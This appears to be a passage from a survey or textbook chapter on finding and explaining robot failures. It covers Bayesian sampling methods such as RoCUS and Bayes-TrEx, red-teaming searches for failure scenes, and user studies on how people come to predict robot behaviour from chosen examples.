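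Designers can tell from a low success rate that something is wrong, but it gives them limited information about why (*Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, 2026). They therefore also test conditions that they suspect will cause trouble, but they can easily suspect the wrong ones. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for picking up and placing objects, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations in which the objects' positions varied. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although a designer might reasonably expect it to cope with such a change. A person standing closer than in training made little difference.

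### Worst cases and likely cases

A search program can look for problems that the designer wouldn't think of, often by searching for the situation in which the robot does worst. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, argue that this worst case may be of little use. In their example, a self-driving car swerves hardest when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, which tells its developers little if the car will only drive in New York City. It would be more useful to know that the car also swerves, less violently, when a pedestrian steps towards it at a lower speed. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for testing on *representative* situations, taking into account how likely each one is.

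Worst-case testing still matters where one failure could kill someone, since rare situations come up once enough cars are on the road. But it only shows that a bad situation exists. A developer who wants to predict what the car will do in ordinary use, or decide which fault to fix first, needs situations the car will meet.

The simplest way to find such situations is to run the robot in many random ones and keep the *k* runs that show the behaviour most strongly. The results depend heavily on the number of runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the car's encounters are with a dangling branch, 29% with a pedestrian and 1% with a farm animal, and that it swerves by 1, 3 and 5 metres respectively. Ten random encounters will contain about seven branches and three pedestrians, with a 90% chance of no farm animals, so a developer who keeps the top five will see pedestrians and branches.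 A thousand encounters will contain about ten farm animals, so nearly all of the top ten will be farm animals.

Bayes' rule gives a way to balance the two considerations. The prior is the probability of meeting each hazard. In place of the usual likelihood, the developer uses a measure of how close the car's swerve $b$ comes to a target $b^*$:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{target}) \propto P(\text{hazard})\; e^{-(b - b^*)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

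The tolerance $\sigma$ determines how quickly a hazard's weight falls as its swerve gets further from the target. The calculation below uses a target of 5 metres and a tolerance of 1 metre.

| Hazard | Prior | Swerve | Closeness to target | Prior × closeness | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 0.70 | 1 m | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.5% |
| Pedestrian | 0.29 | 3 m | 0.135 | 0.039 | 79% |
| Farm animal | 0.01 | 5 m | 1 | 0.010 | 20% |

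A developer who draws examples from this posterior will mostly see the car swerve for pedestrians and sometimes for an animal. Running the car more often makes these proportions more accurate but doesn't shift them towards the animal, whereas changing the tolerance can. At a tolerance of 0.5 metres, 99% of the examples are farm animals. At 2 metres, 4% are farm animals, 63% are pedestrians and 34% are branches. If the car will stay in New York, the developer can set the prior for farm animals to zero, and then more than 99% of the examples are pedestrians.

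### Bayes-TrEx

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for image classifiers before using it in RoCUS. Their earlier method, *BAYES-TREX*, lets a person specify a distribution of images and a target for the classifier's confidence, such as 50% for the digit 1 and 50% for the digit 7. It then samples images that are plausible under the distribution and for which the classifier's confidence is close to the target. For handwritten digits, they learned the distribution with a generative neural network.

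Ordinary test sets contain few images on which a classifier is uncertain or confidently wrong. Among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the classifier was uncertain between two digits on only 12, which covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Bayes-TrEx produced examples for 38 pairs. The test set also seemed to contain 84 confident mistakes, but in 60 of them the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

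To find confident mistakes, the researchers removed a class from the distribution and then sampled images in which the classifier still detected that class with high confidence. One computer-drawn scene held only cubes and cylinders, yet the classifier detected a sphere with 97.1% confidence. When they removed a small red cylinder from the scene, that confidence fell to 0.1%.

They also used the method on a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers and then adapted to handwritten digits. The adaptation raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from 61% to 71%. But on images sampled because the classifier was highly confident, the adapted version was right on 72% and the original on 80%. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence. However, they labelled only 100 images for each classifier, and a gap of 8 points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size.

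### How RoCUS finds situations

RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) replaces the image with a *task*, a concrete situation such as an arrangement of obstacles or a position to reach. The developer first specifies a distribution over tasks that reflects where the robot will work. In a simulator, the robot's controller produces a trajectory for each task, and a *behaviour function* converts the trajectory into a number, such as its length, its jerkiness or its average distance from the nearest obstacle. For the arm with the cup, the function could measure the share of the path that lies above a laptop.

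The developer next chooses a target for this number. In *matching mode*, the target is a particular value. Zhou and colleagues give the example of finding road conditions that make a commute last an hour. Hardly any task will match the value exactly, so a sampler that accepted only exact matches would find a probability of zero almost everywhere and have no information about which way to move. RoCUS therefore relaxes the target with a normal curve, as in the table above, which gives tasks a higher score the closer they come to the value.

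*Maximal mode* is for cases where the developer wants as much of a behaviour as possible and has no particular value in mind. RoCUS first expresses each behaviour value $b$ as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b_0}}, \qquad b_0 = \frac{b - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The target is then $\beta = 1$. The car's average swerve is 1.62 metres with a standard deviation of 0.97, so the branch gets a $\beta$ of 0.35, the pedestrian 0.81 and the farm animal 0.97. The squeezing keeps extreme values from dominating, so the animal is now only slightly closer to the target than the pedestrian. With a tolerance of 0.1, the samples are 82% pedestrians and 18% farm animals. To look for as little of a behaviour as possible, the developer reverses the sign of its measured value.

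It is hard to know what tolerance suits a behaviour like jerkiness, so the developer sets a *volume* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead. In matching mode, RoCUS picks the $\sigma$ for which a share $\alpha$ of ordinary runs falls within $\sqrt{3}\sigma$ of the target:

$$P\left(b^* - \sqrt{3}\sigma \le b \le b^* + \sqrt{3}\sigma\right) = \alpha$$

The factor $\sqrt{3}$ comes from replacing the normal curve with a flat window that has the same standard deviation. So an $\alpha$ of 0.05 means roughly that the samples represent the 5% of ordinary runs closest to the target. The result is the same whether the developer measures in metres or centimetres. In maximal mode, the window covers only values just below 1.

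The correspondence is only approximate, because the normal curve has tails that extend beyond the window. In the car example with a tolerance of 1 metre, the window runs from 3.27 to 6.73 metres and contains only farm animals, so $\alpha$ is 0.01, yet four out of five samples are pedestrians.

With three hazards, anyone can calculate the posterior by hand. With 15 obstacle points that can lie anywhere in an arena, nobody can list the possibilities, so RoCUS uses the *Metropolis-Hastings* algorithm, which wanders through the tasks and spends more time on those with a higher posterior:

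1. Start from a random task, run the controller, and calculate $p$, the task's prior times its closeness to the target.
2. Propose a new task by changing the current one slightly, for example by nudging the obstacles.
3. Run the controller on the new task and calculate $p_{\text{new}}$ in the same way.
4. Move to the new task with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{new}}\, p_{\text{rev}}}{p\, p_{\text{for}}}\right)$, where $p_{\text{for}}$ is the probability of proposing this change and $p_{\text{rev}}$ that of proposing the reverse.
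5. Record the current task, even if it is the old one again, and return to step 2.

If the sampler is at the pedestrian and proposes the farm animal, $p$ is 0.039 and $p_{\text{new}}$ is 0.010. Assuming every change is equally likely to be proposed, the sampler accepts this move with probability 0.25 and always accepts the reverse move. Over a long run, it therefore records about four pedestrians for every animal, which matches the posterior. It doesn't have to compute the total of all the products, because the acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of two of them.

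Zhou and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per analysis and discarded the first 5,000 because those might still depend on the random starting point. Each analysis took one to three hours on a consumer computer with one graphics card. For a controller that makes random choices, they sampled those choices along with the task.

### What RoCUS found

Zhou and colleagues distinguish *intentional* behaviours, which the controller's objective explicitly rewards, from *emergent* ones, which it doesn't specify. If an arm's reward depends only on its distance from a target, reaching the target is intentional. How smoothly the arm moves is emergent, and its motion may be smooth for some targets and jerky for others. Omissions in a reward show up as emergent behaviour, so a developer who tests only the rewarded behaviour will miss them.

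Their first test was a point-sized robot that had to cross a square arena full of irregular obstacles, from the lower left corner to the upper right. They compared three controllers. The first was a planner that grows a tree of random moves until it reaches the goal. The second was a *dynamical system*, a formula that starts from a straight line to the goal and bends the motion around obstacles. The third was an imitation policy, a neural network trained to copy smoothed versions of the planner's paths.

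Zhou and colleagues sampled arenas in which each controller kept close to the straight line. The planner and the dynamical system produced mostly symmetric paths, but the imitation policy mostly went left. Many restarts of the sampler gave the same result. Nothing in the network's architecture favours one side, so they attribute the bias to chance in generating the demonstrations or in training.

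The arenas sampled for the imitation policy also had obstacles right beside its path. This time the demonstrations were the cause, because smoothing had pulled the planner's paths tight around the obstacles. A real robot with slightly imprecise motors could hit them. Neither habit stops the robot from reaching its goal, so a success rate wouldn't reveal either one.

For the other test, Zhou and colleagues simulated an arm with seven joints that had to reach points on either side of a divider on a table. The dynamical system succeeded in fewer than 15% of runs, but it always succeeded when they simulated only the hand. Because successes were rare, they were more informative than failures, so the researchers sampled the targets that the hand came closest to, which were all on the left. The formula steered the hand clear of the divider but ignored the rest of the arm, so the forearm or elbow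 could catch on the divider's edge. This happened more often on the right because of how the joints are arranged. The researchers had widened the divider's edges in the controller's calculations by 7 to 10 centimetres to keep the hand clear. When they increased this margin to 20 centimetres, successful targets appeared on both sides.

They also checked whether the samples show more of the behaviour than ordinary runs do. Each cell in this table gives the average over ordinary runs, then the average over the samples. The learned controller is the imitation policy in the arena and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the arm.

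| Behaviour and target | Dynamical system | Learned controller | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: deviation from straight line, target 0 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Arena: distance from obstacles, target 0 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Arena: distance from obstacles, maximal | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |
| Arm: deviation from straight line, target 0 | 0.980 → 0.913 | 0.858 → 0.762 | 1.223 → 0.897 |

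Every average moved in the intended direction, though some moved only a little. Even in the samples chosen for straightness, the imitation policy deviated from the straight line more than the dynamical system did in ordinary runs. It also stayed closest to obstacles on average, so a developer who measured that distance could have noticed the problem without any sampling. The leftward bias became visible only when the researchers looked at the paths, because deviations of the same size to the left and to the right give the same number.

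Zhou and colleagues also tried picking the top *k* runs, using the dynamical system controller in the arena. With few runs to choose from, the selection didn't show that this controller goes straight when there is an open corridor along the diagonal. With many, it showed the corridor but missed the obstacles that often stand at its two ends. These obstacles matter because the controller keeps bending the robot's path around an obstacle after the robot has passed it. RoCUS samples showed both the corridor and the obstacles at its ends.

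### Someone still has to say what to look for

RoCUS needs a behaviour function, so someone has to specify which behaviour to measure before the search begins. A designer who overlooked laptops when writing the reward will probably not think to measure how long the cup is above one, or to include laptops in the task distribution. People can notice behaviour they didn't ask about, as the leftward bias shows, but only if it happens to appear in samples chosen for another reason.

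Some newer methods start from past failures. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, take recordings of failed runs, infer an explanation for each, and group similar explanations into recurring types of failure that nobody has to define in advance. They tested this on robot manipulation, indoor navigation and driving, and used the groups to decide what training data to collect and to improve systems that watch for failures during operation. The method can only be used after the robot has failed and someone or something has recognised the run as a failure.

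*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the need to list every condition worth testing. Developers run the robot under some known variations, such as different lighting or object colours, and label each run as a success or failure. A neural network then learns to place the runs in an abstract space where those with the same outcome lie close together. A separate agent explores this space through reinforcement learning, earning reward for reaching points whose nearest labelled run is a failure. The reward shrinks with distance from the labelled runs, and the agent loses reward for repeating itself. Developers can then estimate how likely the robot is to fail under an untested variation, such as a red cube. The method found up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than vision-language models, which interpret images and text together.

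The trained agent extrapolates from runs that people chose because they expected trouble, so its predictions become less reliable as new conditions differ more from those runs. It also relies on the success label, which is a bigger limitation for misspecified rewards than for most other faults. If the label records only whether the cup arrived, a search for failures will never return a run in which the arm delivered the cup by carrying it over the laptop. RoCUS can find that run because its behaviour function doesn't have to measure success, but someone must first think to check whether the arm carries the cup over the laptop.

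### Newer searches for varied or likely failures

Several recent methods search for the situations in which a robot does worst, but limit which situations the search can consider. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot drop it or fail to insert it. A user or a vision-language model chooses points on the object's surface that the search may move and others that must stay fixed. The program tries a batch of deformed shapes in a simulator, keeps those on which the robot does worst, and varies them again. On a real arm, the resulting shapes cut the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%, and further training on a difficult shape raised it back to as much as 90%.

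Limits on the deformation keep the shapes physically plausible, but they may still be rare. A developer learns that a slightly different USB plug could make the robot fail, but not how many plugs have that shape. The retraining also works only if the reward is right, because more training on a wrong reward only reinforces the behaviour that reward encourages.

Other work addresses the lack of variety in worst-case searches. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) test large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, including object positions, lighting and camera angle. If a change would make the instruction false, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, Q-DEG makes the smallest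 correction to the scene that keeps the instruction true.

Q-DEG then runs the policy four times in each scene and records the failure rate and the network's internal activity at the start of the run. It reduces the activity to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell in a 100 × 100 grid. The search aims to fill many cells with scenes that have high failure rates, so near-copies of one difficult scene add little. Zhao and colleagues then retrained three policies on their own successful runs in these scenes. The retrained policies performed better in new difficult scenes than policies retrained on data from random variation or from a search for failure alone.

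Again, varied scenes are not necessarily likely ones, because an improbable scene can fill a cell as well as a common one. Q-DEG also needs at least one success per scene to learn from, so it assigns a failure rate of zero to any scene in which all four runs fail. A robot whose wrong reward made it fail every run would therefore look flawless in that scene, even if the success measure detected the fault.

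Work on driving comes closest to RoCUS's aim of finding situations in proportion to how often they occur. *Diffusion models* are neural networks that turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate failures. On five test problems, the model's samples matched the true distribution of failures better than samples from earlier methods did.

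*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared such a model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its search towards the failures it has found. It judged both against failures found by plain random simulation. In one scenario the diffusion model reached a coverage of 0.80, which roughly means that 80% of the true failures had a generated one close by. The cross-entropy method produced many rare or unrealistic failures, and in another scenario it missed two common types. These results from simulated traffic support Zhou and colleagues' objection to worst-case search. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) compressed a 1,000-step model into a single step. The single-step version was much faster, and in three of four intersection scenarios its samples were nearly as good as those of the slow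 version.

All of this requires a clear definition of failure. Collisions are easy to define, but a developer would still need something like a behaviour function for failures that are harder to define, such as a car swerving more than its passengers like.

### Searching without a simulator

Most of these searches need thousands of runs, which is practical only in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues note that RoCUS could in principle use a real robot, since it only needs to run the controller on chosen tasks. They add that testers could replace cars with props. But 10,000 physical runs per question would be too many for most laboratories. Majumdar and colleagues say that building an accurate simulator for a policy that works from camera images can also take months.

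The RoboART system uses an image-editing model to change one factor, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, in photographs from the start of ordinary runs. A vision-language model discards edits that don't show the requested change. RoboART then measures how far each remaining image is from ordinary ones in the internal representation of the robot's policy, and flags those beyond a threshold.

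The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the policy's normal failure rate. If a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 90% of the images edited to show a new condition, the predicted success rate for that condition is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. With an error of 0.19, a robot predicted to succeed half the time could actually succeed less than a third of the time. The predictions were still good enough to decide where to collect more data. Training on new demonstrations from the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised the success rate there two- to sevenfold, and also improved it in conditions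 with no new demonstrations.

People still have to choose which factors RoboART edits, and it measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not whether the robot behaves badly. Sagar and colleagues point out that many unfamiliar situations cause no failure and that robots also fail in familiar ones. A robot with a wrong reward can easily fail in a familiar situation. If there were laptops on the table throughout training, a picture of a laptop would not be unusual compared with the training data, and RoboART would predict normal performance even as the arm carried the cup straight over the laptop.

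### Whether people learn from the examples

Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS are meant to help people form an accurate idea of how a system behaves, but neither paper includes a user study. In both, the researchers interpreted the samples themselves. The repair of the arm controller is good evidence that experts can debug a robot this way. However, working out why the successful targets were all on the left required knowledge of the arm's joints and the software that moves them. A person without that knowledge might see the pattern and not know what to change.

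A search that finds no bad examples doesn't prove that there are none, and Booth and colleagues worry in their ethics statement that developers might trust the system too much after such a search. They also cite research in which people became more compliant when given an explanation, even a nonsensical one. They conclude that researchers have to test whether explanations help people act appropriately, for instance by overriding a wrong decision.

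Samples can also mislead people about how strongly the robot usually behaves, because they are deliberately unrepresentative. In the worked example, the car swerves by 1.6 metres in an average encounter but by 3.4 metres in an average sample. Someone who sees only the samples might conclude that the car is far more erratic than it is. Zhou and colleagues draw the sampled paths over ordinary ones so that viewers can compare them. With thousands of samples, someone also has to decide which ones to show. Choosing samples that let a viewer work out the robot's objective is a separate problem from finding them.

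## Showing behaviour so that people understand the robot

If a viewer sees only a few of the runs that a search such as RoCUS returns, she will learn more from some than from others. On a bare table, for example, an arm moves exactly the same way with or without a laptop penalty. How the runs are arranged also affects what she understands.

### Choosing examples that reveal the objective

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) treat the choice of examples as a teaching problem. They assume that a viewer infers the robot's reward weights from its behaviour, as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm would. A program that has the actual weights can then search for situations in which the robot's behaviour would lead her to them. She doesn't need to be able to write the weights down, as long as she has a sense of the trade-offs, for example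 that a car prioritises getting ahead over keeping its distance.

In the model, the viewer updates her belief about the weights by Bayes' rule. After she has watched the robot's best trajectories $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ in $n$ situations, her belief is

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w)$$

The program picks the situations one at a time, always adding the one that most increases the probability of the robot's actual weights, given the situations already chosen. It stops after ten, or sooner if no other situation would increase that probability.

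Its choices depend on $P(\xi \mid w)$, the probability that the viewer would give to a trajectory if the robot had weights $w$. An *exact* viewer sets this to 1 if the trajectory is the best possible under $w$ and to 0 otherwise, so one movement that falls slightly short of the best rules out a candidate for good. Real people can't judge trajectories that finely. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled approximate viewers, who consider the distance $d$ between the trajectory they saw and the one that would be best under $w$. Some of them rule out a candidate only when $d$ exceeds a tolerance. Others never rule one out completely, but make it less likely as the distance grows:

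$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

The distance can be the reward the robot would have lost, the average physical gap between the two paths, or whether the paths follow different strategies, such as passing a car or staying behind it. If the distance is lost reward, the formula is the same as the noisily rational model, except that the person now makes the inference instead of the robot.

Suppose the arm in the cup task has its original reward (10 for arrival, −0.1 per step) and a weight of zero on laptops. A viewer thinks it equally likely that the arm ignores laptops and that it loses 1 for each step above one. The arm always takes the direct path of 8 steps. On one table this path crosses a laptop for a single step, and a detour would take 10 steps. On another it crosses a laptop for three steps, and a detour would take 12. If the arm did have a laptop penalty, the direct path would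 cost it 0.8 in lost reward in the first case and 2.6 in the second. The detours run an average of 5 and 20 centimetres from the direct path, and a viewer who compares paths by eye has a tolerance of 10 centimetres. Three kinds of viewer would then give these probabilities to the right answer, that the arm ignores laptops:

| What the viewer sees | Exact viewer | Compares rewards, λ = 1 | Compares paths by eye |
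|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laptop under one step of the path | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Laptop under three steps of the path | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The slight crossing and the blatant one are equally good examples for a viewer who infers exactly. A program that allows for either kind of approximate viewer will show the blatant one.

### Predicting a self-driving car

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. In many of the 21,216 possible situations the two never interact, so the drive reveals little. In the informative ones, the car has to choose between two strategies. It can merge ahead of or behind the other vehicle, pass or follow a slower one, and change lanes or speed up when tailgated. The researchers gave the car a reward that did not make it very cautious around other vehicles.

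Participants watched the chosen drives one by one. For each of six new situations, they then picked the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was their confidence rating if they were right and the negative of that rating if they were wrong.

The program designed for viewers who make exact inferences chose a single drive, because that was enough to rule out every other candidate reward function. The best program designed for approximate viewers treated them as comparing paths by eye and ruling out candidates whose paths differed by more than a set tolerance. Among 161 online participants, those taught by this program did significantly better than those who saw the single drive (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, which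 probably exaggerates its lead. The lead doesn't come simply from showing more drives, since the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

Comparing chosen examples with ones a passenger would happen to see is a better test of the idea. Another 28 people watched eight randomly selected drives. They scored lower than people shown drives chosen for the best approximate model of a viewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

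In individual answers, Huang and colleagues found that people did well on strategies they had seen. People who had watched the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The first group seemed to conclude that the car always merges ahead. The researchers then made the program add a drive for every strategy it had left out. Its viewers now did better than those who saw random drives (p = 0.049), though the difference would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Random drives that covered all the strategies were not significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

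This finding is evidence against both the model of the viewer and the choice of examples. Someone who inferred the weights from a drive could work out when the car would brake instead, but people seem to learn a habit first and fill in details later. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate* (2024) presents a method for a robot to estimate what people expect of it, which similarly assumes that people pick out a high-level pattern, such as merging, and make coarse predictions that fit it. Viewers who see the arm cross a laptop should therefore also see a run in which it leaves the direct path, perhaps to avoid a vase. Otherwise they may decide that it always goes straight.

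### Clips of the moments that matter

Other methods show the viewer the moments when the choice of action matters most, without modelling what she infers from them. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. For example, a car is in a critical state when the vehicle in front brakes hard, because it has to slow down at once. An empty highway is not critical, since it hardly matters whether the car speeds up a little or drifts slightly to one side.

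The calculation uses *Q-values*, estimates of return like those that Q-learning keeps, with $Q(s,a)$ as the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$. With $|A|$ possible actions and a threshold $t$, a state is critical if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead measure the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

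$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Amir and Amir's measure of importance can't distinguish a state where only one action is bad from a state where only one is good. Suppose a robot has four possible actions. If three lead to a return of 10 and one leads to 0, the importance is 10, and the best action's return is only 2.5 above the average. If one leads to 10 and three lead to 0, the importance is still 10, but the best action's return is 7.5 above the average.

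Huang and colleagues also tried recognising critical states from the policy alone. They trained the policy with a bonus for acting as randomly as possible, so that it would act consistently only where much is at stake. Without the bonus, a policy can act consistently everywhere, which makes every state look critical. They found the Q-values more reliable, because a policy can also earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

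HIGHLIGHTS goes through 50 simulated runs and keeps five clips of 40 steps. Each clip is built around an important state, so the viewer sees what led up to it and what followed. When a more important state appears, its clip replaces the least important one. The five most important moments may look much alike, so a second version compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary. This lets a less important but different moment stay in the summary. Huang and colleagues deal with the same problem by sorting the most critical tenth of 10,000 steps into ten groups and showing one state from each.

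Amir and Amir asked people which of several Pac-Man agents of different ability should play for them. People were significantly more likely to pick the better player after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than random clips or the first few moments of play, and they found the HIGHLIGHTS clips more helpful. The version that selects more varied clips improved their choices further.

### Which faults viewers notice

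People who can pick the better of two players may still miss particular faults. Huang and colleagues hand-built sets of critical states for the video game Pong, each set containing at most one fault, and tested them with 72 people in six groups. In one faulty set, the policy moved the paddle the wrong way at a critical moment. Another set left out a kind of moment that any player would consider critical, and others included moments that weren't critical. One group saw no states and was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

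The wrong movement sharply reduced people's trust and their willingness to use the policy (p < 0.0001). Missing or unnecessary moments had no significant effect on their ratings. People who saw those sets said slightly more often that they would take over the paddle, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set would still have taken over at a moment like one they had just seen the policy handle correctly.

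A more realistic test used two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, about once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw both policies, each person viewing either critical states, random states or a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so the method increased trust in general as well as directing it towards the better policy.

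### Arranging examples for comparison

In studies like these, each policy gets its own set of clips, so a viewer comparing two policies sees them act in different scenes and has to work out which differences come from the policy and which from the scene. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, applied two theories of how people learn concepts to this problem. Both theories have support from controlled studies and classrooms.

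*Analogical transfer theory* holds that people understand something new by mapping it onto something familiar. The mapping is easier when corresponding parts line up, and people learn more from seeing two examples together than from studying them separately. In one experiment the review cites, novice negotiators were better at applying a strategy to new cases after comparing two cases side by side. For the arm, this suggests drawing two trajectories over each other, with the same start and end points, so that they differ only above the laptop.

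An analogy can also mislead. Pedestrians will expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to move like one, but some of these robots have wheels that let them slide sideways. People find it hard to recall the best comparison on their own, so the review recommends that designers suggest one through the robot's appearance or movement. Only three of the systems it covers tried this. One used animation techniques to show when a robot was about to stop planning and start moving.

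*Variation theory* concerns how people learn to tell what matters from what is incidental. Its central claim is that a person has to see a thing change before she can recognise its effect. It sets out four steps, which for the arm could look like this:

1. *Repetition*: the viewer watches the arm carry the cup across the same table several times.
2. *Contrast*: on that same table, she sees the arm's policy next to a different one, such as a policy that steers around laptops.
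3. *Generalisation*: she sees the arm's own policy with the laptop, the cup and the person in other places.
4. *Fusion*: everything varies at once, as it does in ordinary use. MIT News, in an article on the review, calls this step "variation".

People have to see contrasting policies before they can generalise from a robot's behaviour, because a viewer who has seen only one policy can't tell which parts of the behaviour could have been different. If she sees a robot arm move directly over a laptop, she may think that is the only path an arm can take until she sees another arm go around.

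None of the 35 papers on human-robot teaching in the review followed this sequence, although each made some use of the two theories' principles without referring to them. For example, Huang and colleagues' driving examples hold the policy constant and vary the traffic, so they provide generalisation without contrast. When a person gives feedback while the robot is still learning, the policy, the situation and the action all change at once, so systems that work this way start at fusion.

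The review also found problems with how behaviours were aligned for comparison. In two influential systems that learn from people's preferences, the clips people compared began and ended in different states. Another research team published figures with the trajectories laid over each other, but its participants watched a robot perform them one after another and ranked them from memory. The review suggests a method by Amitai and Amir as a better model. It runs two policies from the same state and shows people where their actions differ.

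It is hard to choose how varied the examples of a robot's behaviour should be. Sequeira and Gervasio found that too much variety confused people about an agent's abilities, while too little made them over- or underestimate those abilities. Extreme examples can also mislead. If a factory worker sees only the furthest points a robot can reach, she will keep too far away from it, even though the robot seldom reaches that far in practice.

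Booth and colleagues mostly chose prominent papers and classified them themselves. Their review shows that robot researchers rarely use the full sequence, but they did not test whether people would learn more if researchers used it.

### A test of contrast

In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on contrast alone. They built on a 2014 study by Dragan and Srinivasa, in which people watched many examples of a robot's motion to become familiar with it. This familiarization helped people predict humanlike motion, but the benefit disappeared as the motion became less natural.

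Horter and colleagues programmed a Franka Panda arm to move in three ways. One was natural, and in the other two the arm rotated its joints one at a time, starting from either the wrist or the shoulder. Participants had to learn the wrist-first motion, which the researchers expected to be the hardest to predict. In each of six test scenarios, participants watched three videos, one for each way of moving between the same two points, and picked the one that matched the robot they had learned about.

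| Teaching | Participants | All scenarios | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Familiarization: 14 wrist-first videos | 19 | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Contrast: 7 pairs, wrist-first beside shoulder-first | 21 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

The untaught group did far worse than the 33% they would have got by guessing, because they nearly always chose the natural motion. People seem to start with a strong expectation that a robot arm will move as their own arm would.

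Overall, contrast did better than familiarization (70.2% against 52.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, or about 0.16 in a two-sided test). The difference in new settings was significant (p = 0.01). However, the reported statistics imply that this test counted each of the 40 participants twice, once for each kind of new setting, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

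Some of the contrast group's improvement could come from recognising a wrong answer rather than from understanding the robot better. The group had already seen the shoulder-first motion labelled as wrong, and that motion was one of the two wrong answers in every test scenario. The familiarization group first saw it in the test. Still, the contrast group did this well after seeing the arm move to only 7 targets, half as many as the familiarization group saw.

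A follow-up, *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning* (Horter, Booth and Gadiraju, 2024), studied a robot arm that picks up and places objects and a simulated car on a highway. It explores how to turn the theory into a series of examples, and reports evidence that this can help people identify an agent's behaviour in new settings. The paper treats identifying behaviour as an intermediate step towards predicting it. The same caution applies to the earlier experiments with the Franka arm and the simulated car, because their participants chose from a few ready-made trajectories, whereas someone standing next to a robot must come up with the possibilities herself.

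### What people infer without help

Most people who watch a robot learn aren't shown carefully chosen examples. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and talked about what they thought was happening. Then 34 people answered questions about videos of two simulated robots. One cleaned up dirt in a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each participant saw three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training.

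People's estimates of how much the robots had learned rose from clip to clip and followed the robots' actual progress, including which of the two was ahead at each stage. Their explanations covered what the robot wanted, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. People mostly described the robot as they would a person, for example as remembering where the vases stood or working out a route. They explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning as the mechanism in only eight cases, although the questionnaire had begun with an introduction to it.

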